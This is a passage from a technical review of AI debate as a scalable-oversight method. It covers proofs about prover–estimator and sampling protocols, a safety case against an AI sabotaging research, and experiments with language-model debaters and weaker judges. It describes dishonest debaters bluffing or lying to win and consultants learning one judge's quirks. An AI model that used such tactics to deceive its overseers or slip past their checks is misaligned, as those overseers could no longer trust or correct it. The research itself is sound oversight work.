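In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes called the technical work impressive but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title "a bit misleading". Irving agreed with her comment.

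Jacob Pfau, a researcher at UK AISI, asked Barnes why, and whether she thought the Bob in the theorem was too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes answered a different point. She said she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, of telling a certain class of honest arguments apart from dishonest ones, because soundness alone is easy to get by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post.

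The physics arguments from that post had many steps that all had to hold together, so ρ was probably large, and an honest Alice who defends one of them under the new rules earns little. But a liar no longer gains anything by bluffing, so a system trained under these rules has no reason to learn to bluff. This doesn't help a user who wanted the physics question answered.

Barnes sees two ways out of the problem. First, it may rarely come up in practice. It may be hard to build an obfuscated argument for an arbitrary claim, and she now thinks it plausible that her own recipe for doing so fails under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. Or most things debaters know may have a compact, stable argument. She can easily think of counterexamples, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any parallel texts, but they may be uncommon. She also says that the honest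 debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Her second hope is a protocol that recognises when an argument follows the structure of the debaters' own understanding. In a proof that the Miller–Rabin test works, the debaters have mathematical concepts they could use to check a proposed step quickly. They have no such concepts for Alice's intervals. A protocol that could detect this difference would let a judge trust long, unstable arguments of the first type, but prover–estimator debate doesn't test for it.

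When another commenter asked for a claim without a stable argument, Barnes replied that stability trades off against compactness, and that the important thing is how fast the judge gains evidence about who is lying while moving through the tree. She read the 2025 definition as excluding any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but an honest Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks as they get deeper. A claim that needs four subclaims has ρ = 4, so ten levels of them reduce the guarantee to 1/4¹¹, or about one in four million.

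Irving added the requirement that Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. Without it, stability would be easy to get with algebraic methods, which can rewrite a problem so that its answer leaves traces in a great many places. These traces would count as plenty of independent evidence, but Alice couldn't work out what they are.

Another commenter worried about judges who are consistently biased, for instance by rating gloomy claims as improbable. Bob would have to either predict the biased ruling or stay consistent with his earlier estimates, and Alice, who writes the subclaims, could exploit either choice. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. He asks first whether the full tree of human judgments would give safe answers, even with small errors in it, and separately whether debate training reproduces those answers. A consistent bias makes the tree itself unreliable, and better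 estimates from Bob can't fix that.

Much of the exchange was about experiments. Irving thinks studies since the original paper have been too small to detect obfuscation, and wants datasets built to provoke it. Barnes wants well-trained judges who engage deeply, and a standard such as getting the right answer very reliably. Studies that aim for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline need many examples, so judges can spend only a little time on each one and can't engage deeply.

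Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by having debaters argue about whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when they can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof. The honest debater would have to argue from a sense of which proof is natural, and Pfau couldn't say what would count as independent evidence for that. He expects language models to generalize much of what they learn on checkable problems to looser questions anyway, so he thinks the practical value of debate depends on the resources needed to make that generalization more reliable.

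### A safety case that relies on the protocol

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in a data centre without an outside connection, on tasks that would take a person one to three weeks, and the danger is that it sabotages the research. Buhl and colleagues had prover–estimator debate in mind as the training method, though they think the argument would carry over to other protocols.

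Their sketch needs a proof that efficient models exist at the equilibrium, where "efficient" means that the estimator needs only a polynomial factor more compute than the prover. Theorem 6.1 meets this standard as long as the number of subclaims stays fixed and the depth grows only logarithmically with n. But the bound of 2.7 × 10¹⁵ times n in the example above also meets it, so meeting the standard is little evidence that a company could afford the training.

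As evidence that training would find the equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues note that a computer can solve simple leader–follower games, small enough to write out as a table, in linear time. They call this weak evidence because debate is not such a game. They also expect that the constants or exponents may be large, because turning a model's learned hunches into steps that a person can judge might take a very large tree of arguments.

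The stability assumption is the claim that small errors in the tree won't change its answers. The sketch leaves the evidence box for this assumption empty, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to support it. As they describe the protocol, it returns no answer to an unstable query, so a failure of the assumption makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe.

Their plan would also require extra computation after training. During deployment, the company would use debate to evaluate each of the system's answers and actions, and would regularly retrain the system on the results so that it can't drift away from the behaviour it learned. A separate copy would then debate each finished research paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every debate.

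### An attempt with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the game, in what they describe as the first complete test of the protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long, and each debate was about whether one proposed answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, a very small model. Larger commercial models acted as the judge, checking the last claim several times and taking a majority vote.

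Guan and Hou ran three debates on each question in every training step. They then trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and after every fifth step they also trained the prover on its rewards. This follows the advice to update the estimator more often than the prover. It departs from the theory in one respect, because they trained the estimator on accuracy alone and didn't give it the opposite of the prover's reward.

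Neither player learned much in up to 100 steps. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 without a clear trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and it behaved much like the untrained model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent at every level, although it could see the whole passage.

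Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training can't necessarily reach an equilibrium that exists in theory, and they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. But they also list small models, shallow debates, noisy verdicts and a lack of training on how to split claims as likely reasons for the result. Any of these could explain it, so their evidence doesn't show whether the failure is structural or due to scale. The theorem assumes stable splits and a prover who knows the answers, so it doesn't cover a prover that can't write relevant subclaims.

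The experiment also doesn't yet test obfuscation, because Guan and Hou kept the trees too shallow for it to arise and had no examples with hidden flaws. The theorem relies on the estimator having more computation than the prover, but they didn't give the estimator a larger model or more computation per debate, and they didn't measure how much it would need. Even without that advantage, training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 steps took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory. Guan and Hou propose to start again with claims that a program can check, train the estimator until its probabilities are reliable, and only then let the two models play against each other.

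In the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, Bob no longer has to estimate anything.

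## Debate by sampling stable arguments, and the limit on what it can save

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice states an answer for each subclaim, and Bob draws one of them at random to examine.

In their example, an AI system has done a social science research project and claims that one of its statistical modelling assumptions is sound. Suppose everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of the 99 published papers on the question are correct and support it. Alice says whether each paper is correct and supports the claim. A simple program that everyone accepted beforehand, here a majority vote, combines her 99 answers. If the result differs from her claim, she loses at once.

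Bob then works out how many of her answers would have to be wrong to overturn the result. If that number is too small, he shows this to the judge and Alice loses. Otherwise he draws one paper at random, and Alice defends her answer about it in the same way, by splitting it into smaller subclaims and answering those. After d rounds, a person answers the one small question left, and Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

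The agreed program may also reject a correct split that is hard for people to recognise as valid, in which case Alice loses. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument whose structure a person can follow, even though nobody will read most of it.

### How many answers would have to be wrong

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her. If her claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of those 66 answers are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26 per cent) of finding a false answer. He ignores the 33 papers she has conceded, since correcting a mistake there could only help her.

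If she says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one false answer is enough to make her claim of a majority wrong, and Bob may have only a 1 in 50 chance of drawing it. If the claim needs all 99 papers, his chance can fall to 1 in 99.

The reciprocal of each of these chances is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. It is 66/17, or about 3.9, in the first case, 50 in the second and 99 in the third. An argument that needs all of its q subclaims has ρ = q. The same ρ limited how much doubt Bob could cast on a conclusion in prover–estimator debate.

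The general definition uses groups of answers. A group is a sensitive block if reversing every answer in it would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each answer a weight of zero or more and solves this problem:

minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, where the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Finding the smallest possible total, ρ, is a linear program. Bob draws answer i with probability t_i/ρ. When 66 papers support the claim, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17.

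The weights needn't be equal. Suppose the claim also depends on the premise that the papers studied the same kind of data as Alice did. Reversing that answer overturns the claim, so the premise is a sensitive block by itself and gets a weight of 1. This raises ρ to about 4.9. Bob now draws the premise about one time in five and any particular paper about one time in 83. Each further premise of this kind would add 1 to ρ.

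Sensitivity also depends on which side Alice is arguing. If she says that all 99 papers support the assumption, ρ is 99. If she says that at least one doesn't, she only has to name one such paper, and ρ is 1 because Bob always examines that paper.

Li and colleagues say that Bob can compute his strategy efficiently. For a majority vote this is easy, because the papers are interchangeable and one condition, 17t ≥ 1, covers all the blocks. A rule that treated each of 99 subclaims differently could have far too many sensitive blocks to list, and Bob would then need another way to solve the program.

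The developer sets the limit on ρ. With a limit of 4, Alice's 66 papers pass. If she claimed only 65, then 16 false answers would overturn the majority, ρ would be 65/16 = 4.06, and she would lose. Bob can show the judge that a 50-to-49 argument is too sensitive by naming 50 papers, each of which would reverse the vote on its own if its answer were false.

Li and colleagues call this a natural restriction on arguments that rest on fuzzy human judgment, since these shouldn't fail because of one piece of evidence. But the restriction also applies to arguments for true claims. If the papers really split 50 to 49, an honest Alice loses with this argument and has to find a better one or drop the claim.

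### Why a random choice is enough

Suppose Alice's answer to the question in dispute is wrong, but her subclaims pass both checks. If she had answered every subclaim correctly, the agreed program would have returned the opposite answer. Reversing all her false answers therefore reverses the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. Bob's weights on that block add up to at least 1, and all his weights add up to at most ρ, so he draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

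The debate then moves to that subclaim, where Alice is again defending a wrong answer, so the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the chance that she has already lost or is still defending a wrong answer is at least 1/ρ^d. If she is still defending a wrong answer, the judge rules against her.

The calculation doesn't depend on how Alice chose her answers, so it holds even if she is lying and has unlimited computing power. Changing her lies after each of Bob's draws doesn't lower his chance in the next round.

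For ρ = 4 and three levels, a liar loses each debate with probability at least 1/64, so her chance of getting through 293 debates without a loss is at most (63/64)²⁹³, just under 1 per cent.

| Alice's argument at each of three levels | ρ | Debates a liar is sure to lose, on average | Debates for a 99% chance of catching her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers in favour | 3.9, rounded up to 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
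| 50 of 99 papers in favour | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 papers needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

In the lower two rows, checking every final claim that matters takes fewer rulings than sampling. With 50 papers in favour at each level, there are only 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 such claims, and checking them all takes less than a quarter as many rulings as 576,000 random debates.

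In the first row, each extra level multiplies the number of debates by 4 and the number of final claims by 99. With ten levels, a developer would need about 4.8 million debates, while the tree would have about 9 × 10¹⁹ final claims. Li and colleagues assume that the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, which keeps the number of debates polynomial in that length.

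### What each side pays

Bob never finds out which subclaim is false. He has to understand how the answers combine but needs no knowledge of the subject, so a short program with a random number generator could play his part. In the earlier protocols, he had to rerun the disputed computation or give probabilities that Alice couldn't bet against.

For the earlier tree, with four subclaims per split, ten levels and ρ = 2, the bound on Bob's work in prover–estimator debate was far larger than the tree itself. Under the sampling protocol, a liar loses each debate on this tree with probability at least 1 in 1,024, so 4,714 debates are enough to catch her with 99 per cent probability.

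This method requires more debates instead of extra work from Bob, and each debate ends with a human ruling. At ten seconds per ruling, 293 rulings take 49 minutes, while ruling on all 970,299 final claims would take 112 days.

The honest Alice saves much less work than the judge. She answers 99 subclaims at each of three levels, or 297 per debate. Over 293 debates this comes to 87,021 answers, about an eleventh of the 980,199 subclaims in the whole tree. The judge does about a 3,300th of the work of answering everything. Alice can reduce her share further by storing her answers and reusing them, since the 99 subclaims at the top level are the same in every debate.

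How much more work one debate takes her than solving the question alone depends on how hard the subclaims are. Under the theorem, she can take on the order of d × (T_D + q × T) steps, where T is the time she needs to answer any one question in the tree and T_D is the time she needs to split one. If each of the 99 subclaims takes a 99th of the work of the original question, answering them all takes about as much work as solving the question a second time, and the lower levels add little. But if she answers the original question through a learned shortcut and the subclaims are no easier for her, a single debate takes 297 times the work of answering the question alone.

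The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice knows how the judge will rule on every final claim. If she and the judge disagree on one final claim in a hundred, she loses about three of the 293 debates and has only a 5 per cent chance of winning all of them. A liar loses four or five more on average. The developer can therefore no longer fail Alice for a single loss and has to compare rates of losing, which takes more debates. A stable argument protects the conclusion from a few scattered errors, but Alice still loses any debate that ends on one of them.

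### Strategies that don't depend on the opponent

An honest Alice wins every debate, whatever Bob does, because every answer he can pick is correct. Bob's procedure has the same guarantee against every Alice. Honest play is therefore a dominant strategy for both sides, and Alice can't get away with lying on a few questions, as she might in prover–estimator debate.

Bob's random procedure can be called dominant only over the whole series of debates. In a single debate, if Bob knows where the lie is, he should go straight to it and is certain to win. Over 293 debates, the random procedure already catches the liar 99 per cent of the time, so knowing where the lie is hardly changes the result, although it would make nearly all of the reruns unnecessary.

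The reruns matter for training too. A liar can win 63 of 64 debates, so if Alice earns a point for each win, lying lowers her reward by about 1.6 per cent. With ten levels and the same ρ, it lowers her reward by less than a millionth, which would be hard to detect in the noise of training. A developer could reward her only if she wins all 293 debates. Lying would then earn almost nothing, but every training question would need 293 debates.

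Training may also fail to find a winning strategy that exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. It constructs a case in which opposing debaters can answer half of all questions wrongly, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. In another example, the critic aims to minimise its losses against the strongest possible opponent. It would lose every round to that opponent whatever it did, so a critic that never makes a real challenge counts as optimal, and a wrong answer then has a one in four chance of surviving forever.

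### Why other protocols can't do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box.

In the proof, an honest Bob and the judge work together as a single checker. The checker sees the entire tree of subclaims and may talk to Alice without limit, so only its questions to the human-judgment oracle count. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that asks m questions can tell a true claim from some false one with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d. To be wrong at most 1 per cent of the time, it has to ask at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions. For ρ^d = 64, that is 63 questions, and the sampling protocol uses 293, so no protocol of this kind could reduce the number by more than a factor of five.

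The proof starts from a tree in which Alice's claim is true and finds final claims that can be changed to make it false with little chance that the checker notices. However the checker chooses which final claims to look at, there are so many overlapping ways to reverse the conclusion that at least one uses only claims it seldom looks at. Li and colleagues find such a set from the top down. They choose a group of subclaims that the checker rarely looks into and whose reversal changes the conclusion, then do the same inside each of them. In the example with 66 papers in favour, at least 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 final claims must change. Until the checker asks about one of the changed claims, it sees exactly what it would have seen if Alice's claim were true.

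The bound holds only if all the final questions are different. If Alice's 99 subclaims were 99 copies of the same question, one answer would settle them all.

The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge asks one question but Bob checks every entry in the transcript. It also means that Bob knows nothing about human judgment except what he learns by asking. A trained model, however, has already learned a great deal about what people would say. If it can recognise the false subclaim at each level, it reaches the lie in d steps. Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, and they leave open whether one that did could beat their bound.

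Alice's argument about the 600-digit number is at the other extreme. She needs all ten intervals to be free of factors, so ρ = q = 10, and ρ^d equals the size of the tree. After six rounds, sampling catches her in one debate in a million, the same rate as guessing. A limit of 4 on ρ defeats the bluff, because she loses as soon as she presents the intervals. But it also prevents an honest Alice from using the same argument for a number that really is prime. If the developer raises the limit to 10 to allow the honest argument, a lying Alice is again almost certain to win.

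A true claim about primality can have a much more stable argument. The Miller–Rabin test checks a number against randomly chosen smaller numbers, called bases. A prime passes with every base, and a composite number passes with at most a quarter of them. Suppose a computer draws 99 bases and Alice claims that the number passes with most of them. If the number is prime, it passes with all 99. Reversing the majority would take 50 wrong answers, so ρ is 99/50, or about 2. Bob picks one base, and the judge runs the test on it with a computer. The bases have to be random, because otherwise a liar would pick ones that a composite number passes.

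This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the bound depends on the tree that Alice presents and treats every final question as a black box. Trying divisors one at a time ignores the structure of arithmetic, which the Miller–Rabin test uses. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could use the structure of human judgment in this way, because they would essentially have to "read the code" that implements it.

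### Proofs without an opponent

If Bob only samples at random, the judge could do the sampling instead. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed how one system can convince a weak verifier without an opponent if the computation is robust. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Their cheapest protocol for this case works as follows:

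1. Alice runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. She condenses the record into a short string with a hash tree and sends the string to the verifier. She can later reveal any entry, and the verifier can check it against the string, but she can't feasibly change one.
3. Using a cryptographic protocol by Joe Kilian from 1992, she convinces the verifier that a record matching the string leads to her result. The verifier doesn't read the record.
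4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

For ε = 1 per cent, the verifier checks 200 entries. If more than 1 per cent of the record is false, the chance that all 200 are correct is at most 13.4 per cent, and repeating the check lowers that chance further. The number of human answers doesn't depend on the length of the computation.

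The guarantee holds only against liars with polynomial computing power, because a liar with unlimited power could find two records that condense to the same string. Chen and colleagues also give a version that holds against liars with unlimited power, but it needs more questions when later ones depend on earlier answers, and its verifier does more work as the computation gets longer.

The bound on honest Alice's running time is also looser than the T log T steps of doubly-efficient debate. Her time is polynomial in the size of the computation, multiplied by 1/ε, and depending on the polynomial's exponent, the cryptography could take far more steps than the computation it certifies.

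With this method, a liar in the tree with 66 of 99 papers in favour at every level has to falsify at least 4,913 of the 970,299 final answers, or about 0.5 per cent. A verifier that draws uniformly from all of them needs about 900 human answers to catch her with 99 per cent probability, three times as many as in the sampling protocol. Alice also has to produce and condense all 970,299 answers, while in the sampling protocol she gives at most 87,021, but the verifier doesn't have to run 293 debates.

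Part of the difference comes from the equal weights. In the example with the added premise, one false answer among 100 overturns the claim. A verifier who samples evenly finds it one time in 100, while Bob, using his weights, finds it one time in five. Li and colleagues describe robustness as a special case of low sensitivity in which all the weights are equal. Chen and colleagues, however, cover some computations that don't split into a tree with the same rule at every level.

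Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers, but less well against a liar. Suppose a claim depends on 99 subclaims, and nine people answer each one. With a single answer per subclaim, Alice needs one false answer in 99 to lie. With nine, she needs five in 891, or about one in 178, so the verifier is less likely to find her lie. Chen and colleagues say we still need a theory of how far redundancy can produce robustness.

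Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that single-prover proofs can't work for every computation that consults a black box.

Their other protocol drops the requirement that the computation be robust and instead assumes that a low-degree polynomial can reproduce the oracle's answers. Alice encodes her list of questions as one polynomial, G, and the answers as another, F, and commits to both. The verifier picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from her, and asks the oracle once whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If any answer is false, F differs from the polynomial that gives the true answers. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so the verifier will almost certainly detect the error with one question, even if only one answer in a million is false.

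To do this, Alice has to ask the oracle more questions. She may need up to S × d questions to construct F, where S is the size of the computation and d is the degree of the oracle's polynomial. For a million steps and a degree of 100, that is up to 100 million.

Chen and colleagues have in mind oracles such as a fixed copy of the web, because any database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind. Human judgment is different because a person can say whether a study has a clear flaw, but the random point u usually doesn't correspond to any question they could be asked in ordinary language.

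Neither protocol covers the hardest cases of supervision, because the verifier must have a description of the computation and lack only the time to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can write such a description, as when people train a system to do something they don't know how to do themselves. They haven't tested the protocols on real tasks, and they list two open questions, which tasks are robust enough and whether the protocols would be efficient in practice.

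## Experiments that give language-model debaters more search and training

Theorems can bound the computation an honest debater needs, but they can't show whether real language models use extra computation to argue better for true answers or for false ones. Since 2023, several groups have tested this by giving language-model debaters more search or training and checking which side gained.

Most of these groups report judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. When two copies of a model debate and one has to defend the correct answer, the judge is right exactly when the honest side wins, so accuracy is also the honest side's win rate. Suppose accuracy is 70 per cent, and both sides then get sixteen times as much computation. If it rises to 76 per cent, the extra computation helped the honest side more than the liar. If it stays at 70 per cent, either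 both sides gained equally or the judge was ignoring the debaters.

### Sixteen drafts of every argument

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the reading questions on which Guan and Hou later tried prover–estimator debate. Only the debaters could read the science-fiction story, which was about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) long. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. They argued for three rounds with at most 150 words per speech. A program checked their quotations against the story and marked the genuine ones, and the judge had instructions to trust only those.

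To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling. A debater writes N versions of an argument, and another model, which can't see the story either, picks the one most likely to convince the judge. With N = 16, the two debaters write 96 drafts over three rounds, and the judge reads six of them. Khan and colleagues also tried critique and refinement, where a model writes several critiques of a draft and the debater rewrites the draft using the most helpful one. For the same number of model calls, best-of-N alone made the debaters more persuasive than critique and refinement did.

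| Judge | Question only | One consultant | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

A consultant is a single model that argues for an answer with no opponent, and here it defended the wrong answer half the time. The 89 per cent figure comes from earlier readers who answered the same kind of question. When people judged the debates, they did nearly as well as people who had read the story.

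Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of search. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time. Each debater got one rating for defending correct answers and another for wrong ones. Debaters scored higher on the correct side, and the difference was larger for stronger debaters. When copies of the same debater argued over new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debater was stronger.

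With consultants, accuracy instead fell as more search made them more persuasive, because the search helped them more in defending wrong answers than right ones. The person or model judging a consultant cannot see what the other side would have said.

On these questions, extra search favoured the honest side when both sides got it. This probably depends a lot on verified quotations, since a debater with the right answer usually has a real passage to point to. Accuracy dropped when the debaters could only argue, without verified quotations, and rose well above its level in the normal setting when they could only quote. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

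The models had been trained to be helpful and honest before the experiment, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues chose questions and prompts to reduce this, but part of the honest side's lead may still come from the models' training against lying.

They also read all the debates that the human judges got wrong. The most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. A better passage was in the story, but the debater hadn't found it or hadn't seen that it mattered. This suggests that more computation would help the honest side, but it's unclear how much. GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness stopped improving at around 16 drafts, but the run with 32 drafts also used a more random sampling setting, so it doesn't clearly show a limit.

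Other uses of extra computation helped the honest side less. Longer debates didn't make the judge more accurate, and weaker judges got worse after the second round. Khan and colleagues think this suggests that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. Extra computation for the judge was more useful. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and the judge only has to read a short transcript three times, with no extra work from the debaters.

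### When the judge can see everything but is worse at the task

Hiding the story from the judge takes away information but leaves the judge's ability unchanged. Supervision is harder when the judge can see the whole problem and still can't solve it, as with Alice's pull request.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared both kinds of gap between debaters and judge. The study used nine tasks of 128 questions each and about five million model calls. In three tasks, only the debaters could read the article the questions were about. In five others, including school mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The last task mixed text and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

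On the hidden-article tasks, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than alone, in line with Khan and colleagues' earlier result. On the tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as able as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

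Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested whether search helps. Choosing the best of four drafts instead of using a single draft raised the debaters' ratings but didn't significantly change the judge's accuracy. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since best-of-N selection approximates training with less compute. All their debaters did better when they defended the correct answer, but on tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

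This is weaker evidence against the honest side than it looks. Four drafts is a small number to search over, and the debater model picked its own best draft, while Khan and colleagues had a model standing in for the judge pick it. On the tasks with nothing hidden, the judge's verdicts also depended less on who was arguing. A judge that mostly goes by its own answer will be about as accurate however well the debaters argue, so its accuracy wouldn't show the effect of more search on either side.

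Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also let one debater choose its answer and had the other argue against it. This is closer to real use, where a system argues for its own best answer. The debater chose correctly 84 per cent of the time on the tasks with no hidden information. The judge noticed wrong answers far more often with an opponent present than with a lone consultant, but the opponent sometimes talked the judge out of a correct answer.

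### Training debaters on the judge's verdicts

Best-of-N leaves the model itself unchanged. Training changes it, and a model can learn tricks that it would rarely produce in sixteen drafts.

The AI company Anthropic (2023) described an early set-up with self-play and a judge trained on questions whose answers the experimenters knew. The judge read the entire debate instead of following one branch of an argument tree down to a small claim. Anthropic expected this to be less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to settle and others perhaps impossible. In most later experiments the judge also read the whole debate, so they don't test the rules that let a judge read only a small part of a long argument.

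Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first training run that clearly made a judge more accurate. The debater, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, was much smaller than the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained to give calibrated probabilities. The debater's only advantage was that it could read the story.

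The debater's training used a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two of its own responses. At each of its two turns in a debate, the debater wrote two speeches, and the debate split into a branch for each, giving four finished debates. The judge's average confidence at the ends of each speech's branches determined how much better one speech was rated than the other. Each round of training used 1,252 questions argued from both sides, so the judge gave about 10,000 verdicts.

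The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5 per cent of debates, but judge accuracy in debates between copies of the same model rose by only 4 percentage points. Most of what the debaters learned therefore helped them argue either side, and only a small part favoured the correct side. The rise in accuracy was statistically significant, though, and judge accuracy was never part of the reward.

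The consultants also learned to persuade. The judge agreed with them 36 per cent of the time before this training and about half the time after it, but its accuracy didn't improve. The fully trained debater quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than the starting version, while the consultant quoted 70 per cent fewer and repeated itself. The debaters' win rates carried over almost perfectly to GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against. The consultants' win rates carried over much less, which suggests that the consultants had learned the quirks of one judge.

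Arnesen and colleagues then tested what the opponent contributes. In one comparison, the judge read side-by-side arguments from two consultants, one defending each answer, who never saw what the other wrote.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

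These figures are averages over all stages of training. Most of the benefit comes from the judge hearing both cases, and debates with one speech per side did as well as debates with rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refuting the opponent affected the judge's decision.

In the 2018 proposal, the honest debater wins by finding the flaw in the other side's case, and the computation needed for that search can grow enormously. In these debates, the honest debater could win just by writing a good essay with real quotations. The experiment shows that training can help the honest debater when it doesn't have to find a flaw in its opponent's argument.

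### Newer models, and a critic who may agree

Experiments with newer models have kept producing mixed results, but they have also made it clearer when debate helps.

The honest side's lead comes partly from the models' own beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they defend what they already believe, though arguing against their beliefs can produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments. If a model usually believes the correct answer, assigning it the wrong side puts it at a disadvantage that doesn't come from the rules of debate. A model that had learned to deceive might not have this disadvantage.

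*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) takes into account what judges believed before the debate, so that a judge who already knew the answer doesn't count as a success. Its results for language-model judges are mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although the drop was not quite statistically significant.

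Studies differ on whether people or language models are better judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, human judges beat language models by 12 points. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the reverse, with language models playing personas reaching 78.5 per cent accuracy after a debate and human judges 70.1 per cent. Its debates were about contested factual claims, such as those about COVID-19, on which many people already have firm views.

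*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does not force either debater to lie. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees. Both can win or lose. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The judge's score is macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score. The percentages in the table are the share of problems each model solves by itself.

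| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score against a lone consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
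| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

According to Elasky and colleagues, the gain depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge then checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two pairs without a gain, where the judges checked less once a critic had spoken and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since Qwen3.5-35B was further ahead of its judge than Qwen3.5-122B was. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a law.

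Where the critic helped, it did so mostly by making the judge approve fewer wrong solutions. These approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejections of correct solutions hardly changed. Rebuttals again added nothing, so a single critique worked as well with less computation.

The critic needed little computation here because of the tasks. On the programming problems, it had the same job as Bob in the code review, but the programs were short enough for it to find the error in one attempt.

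### Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge

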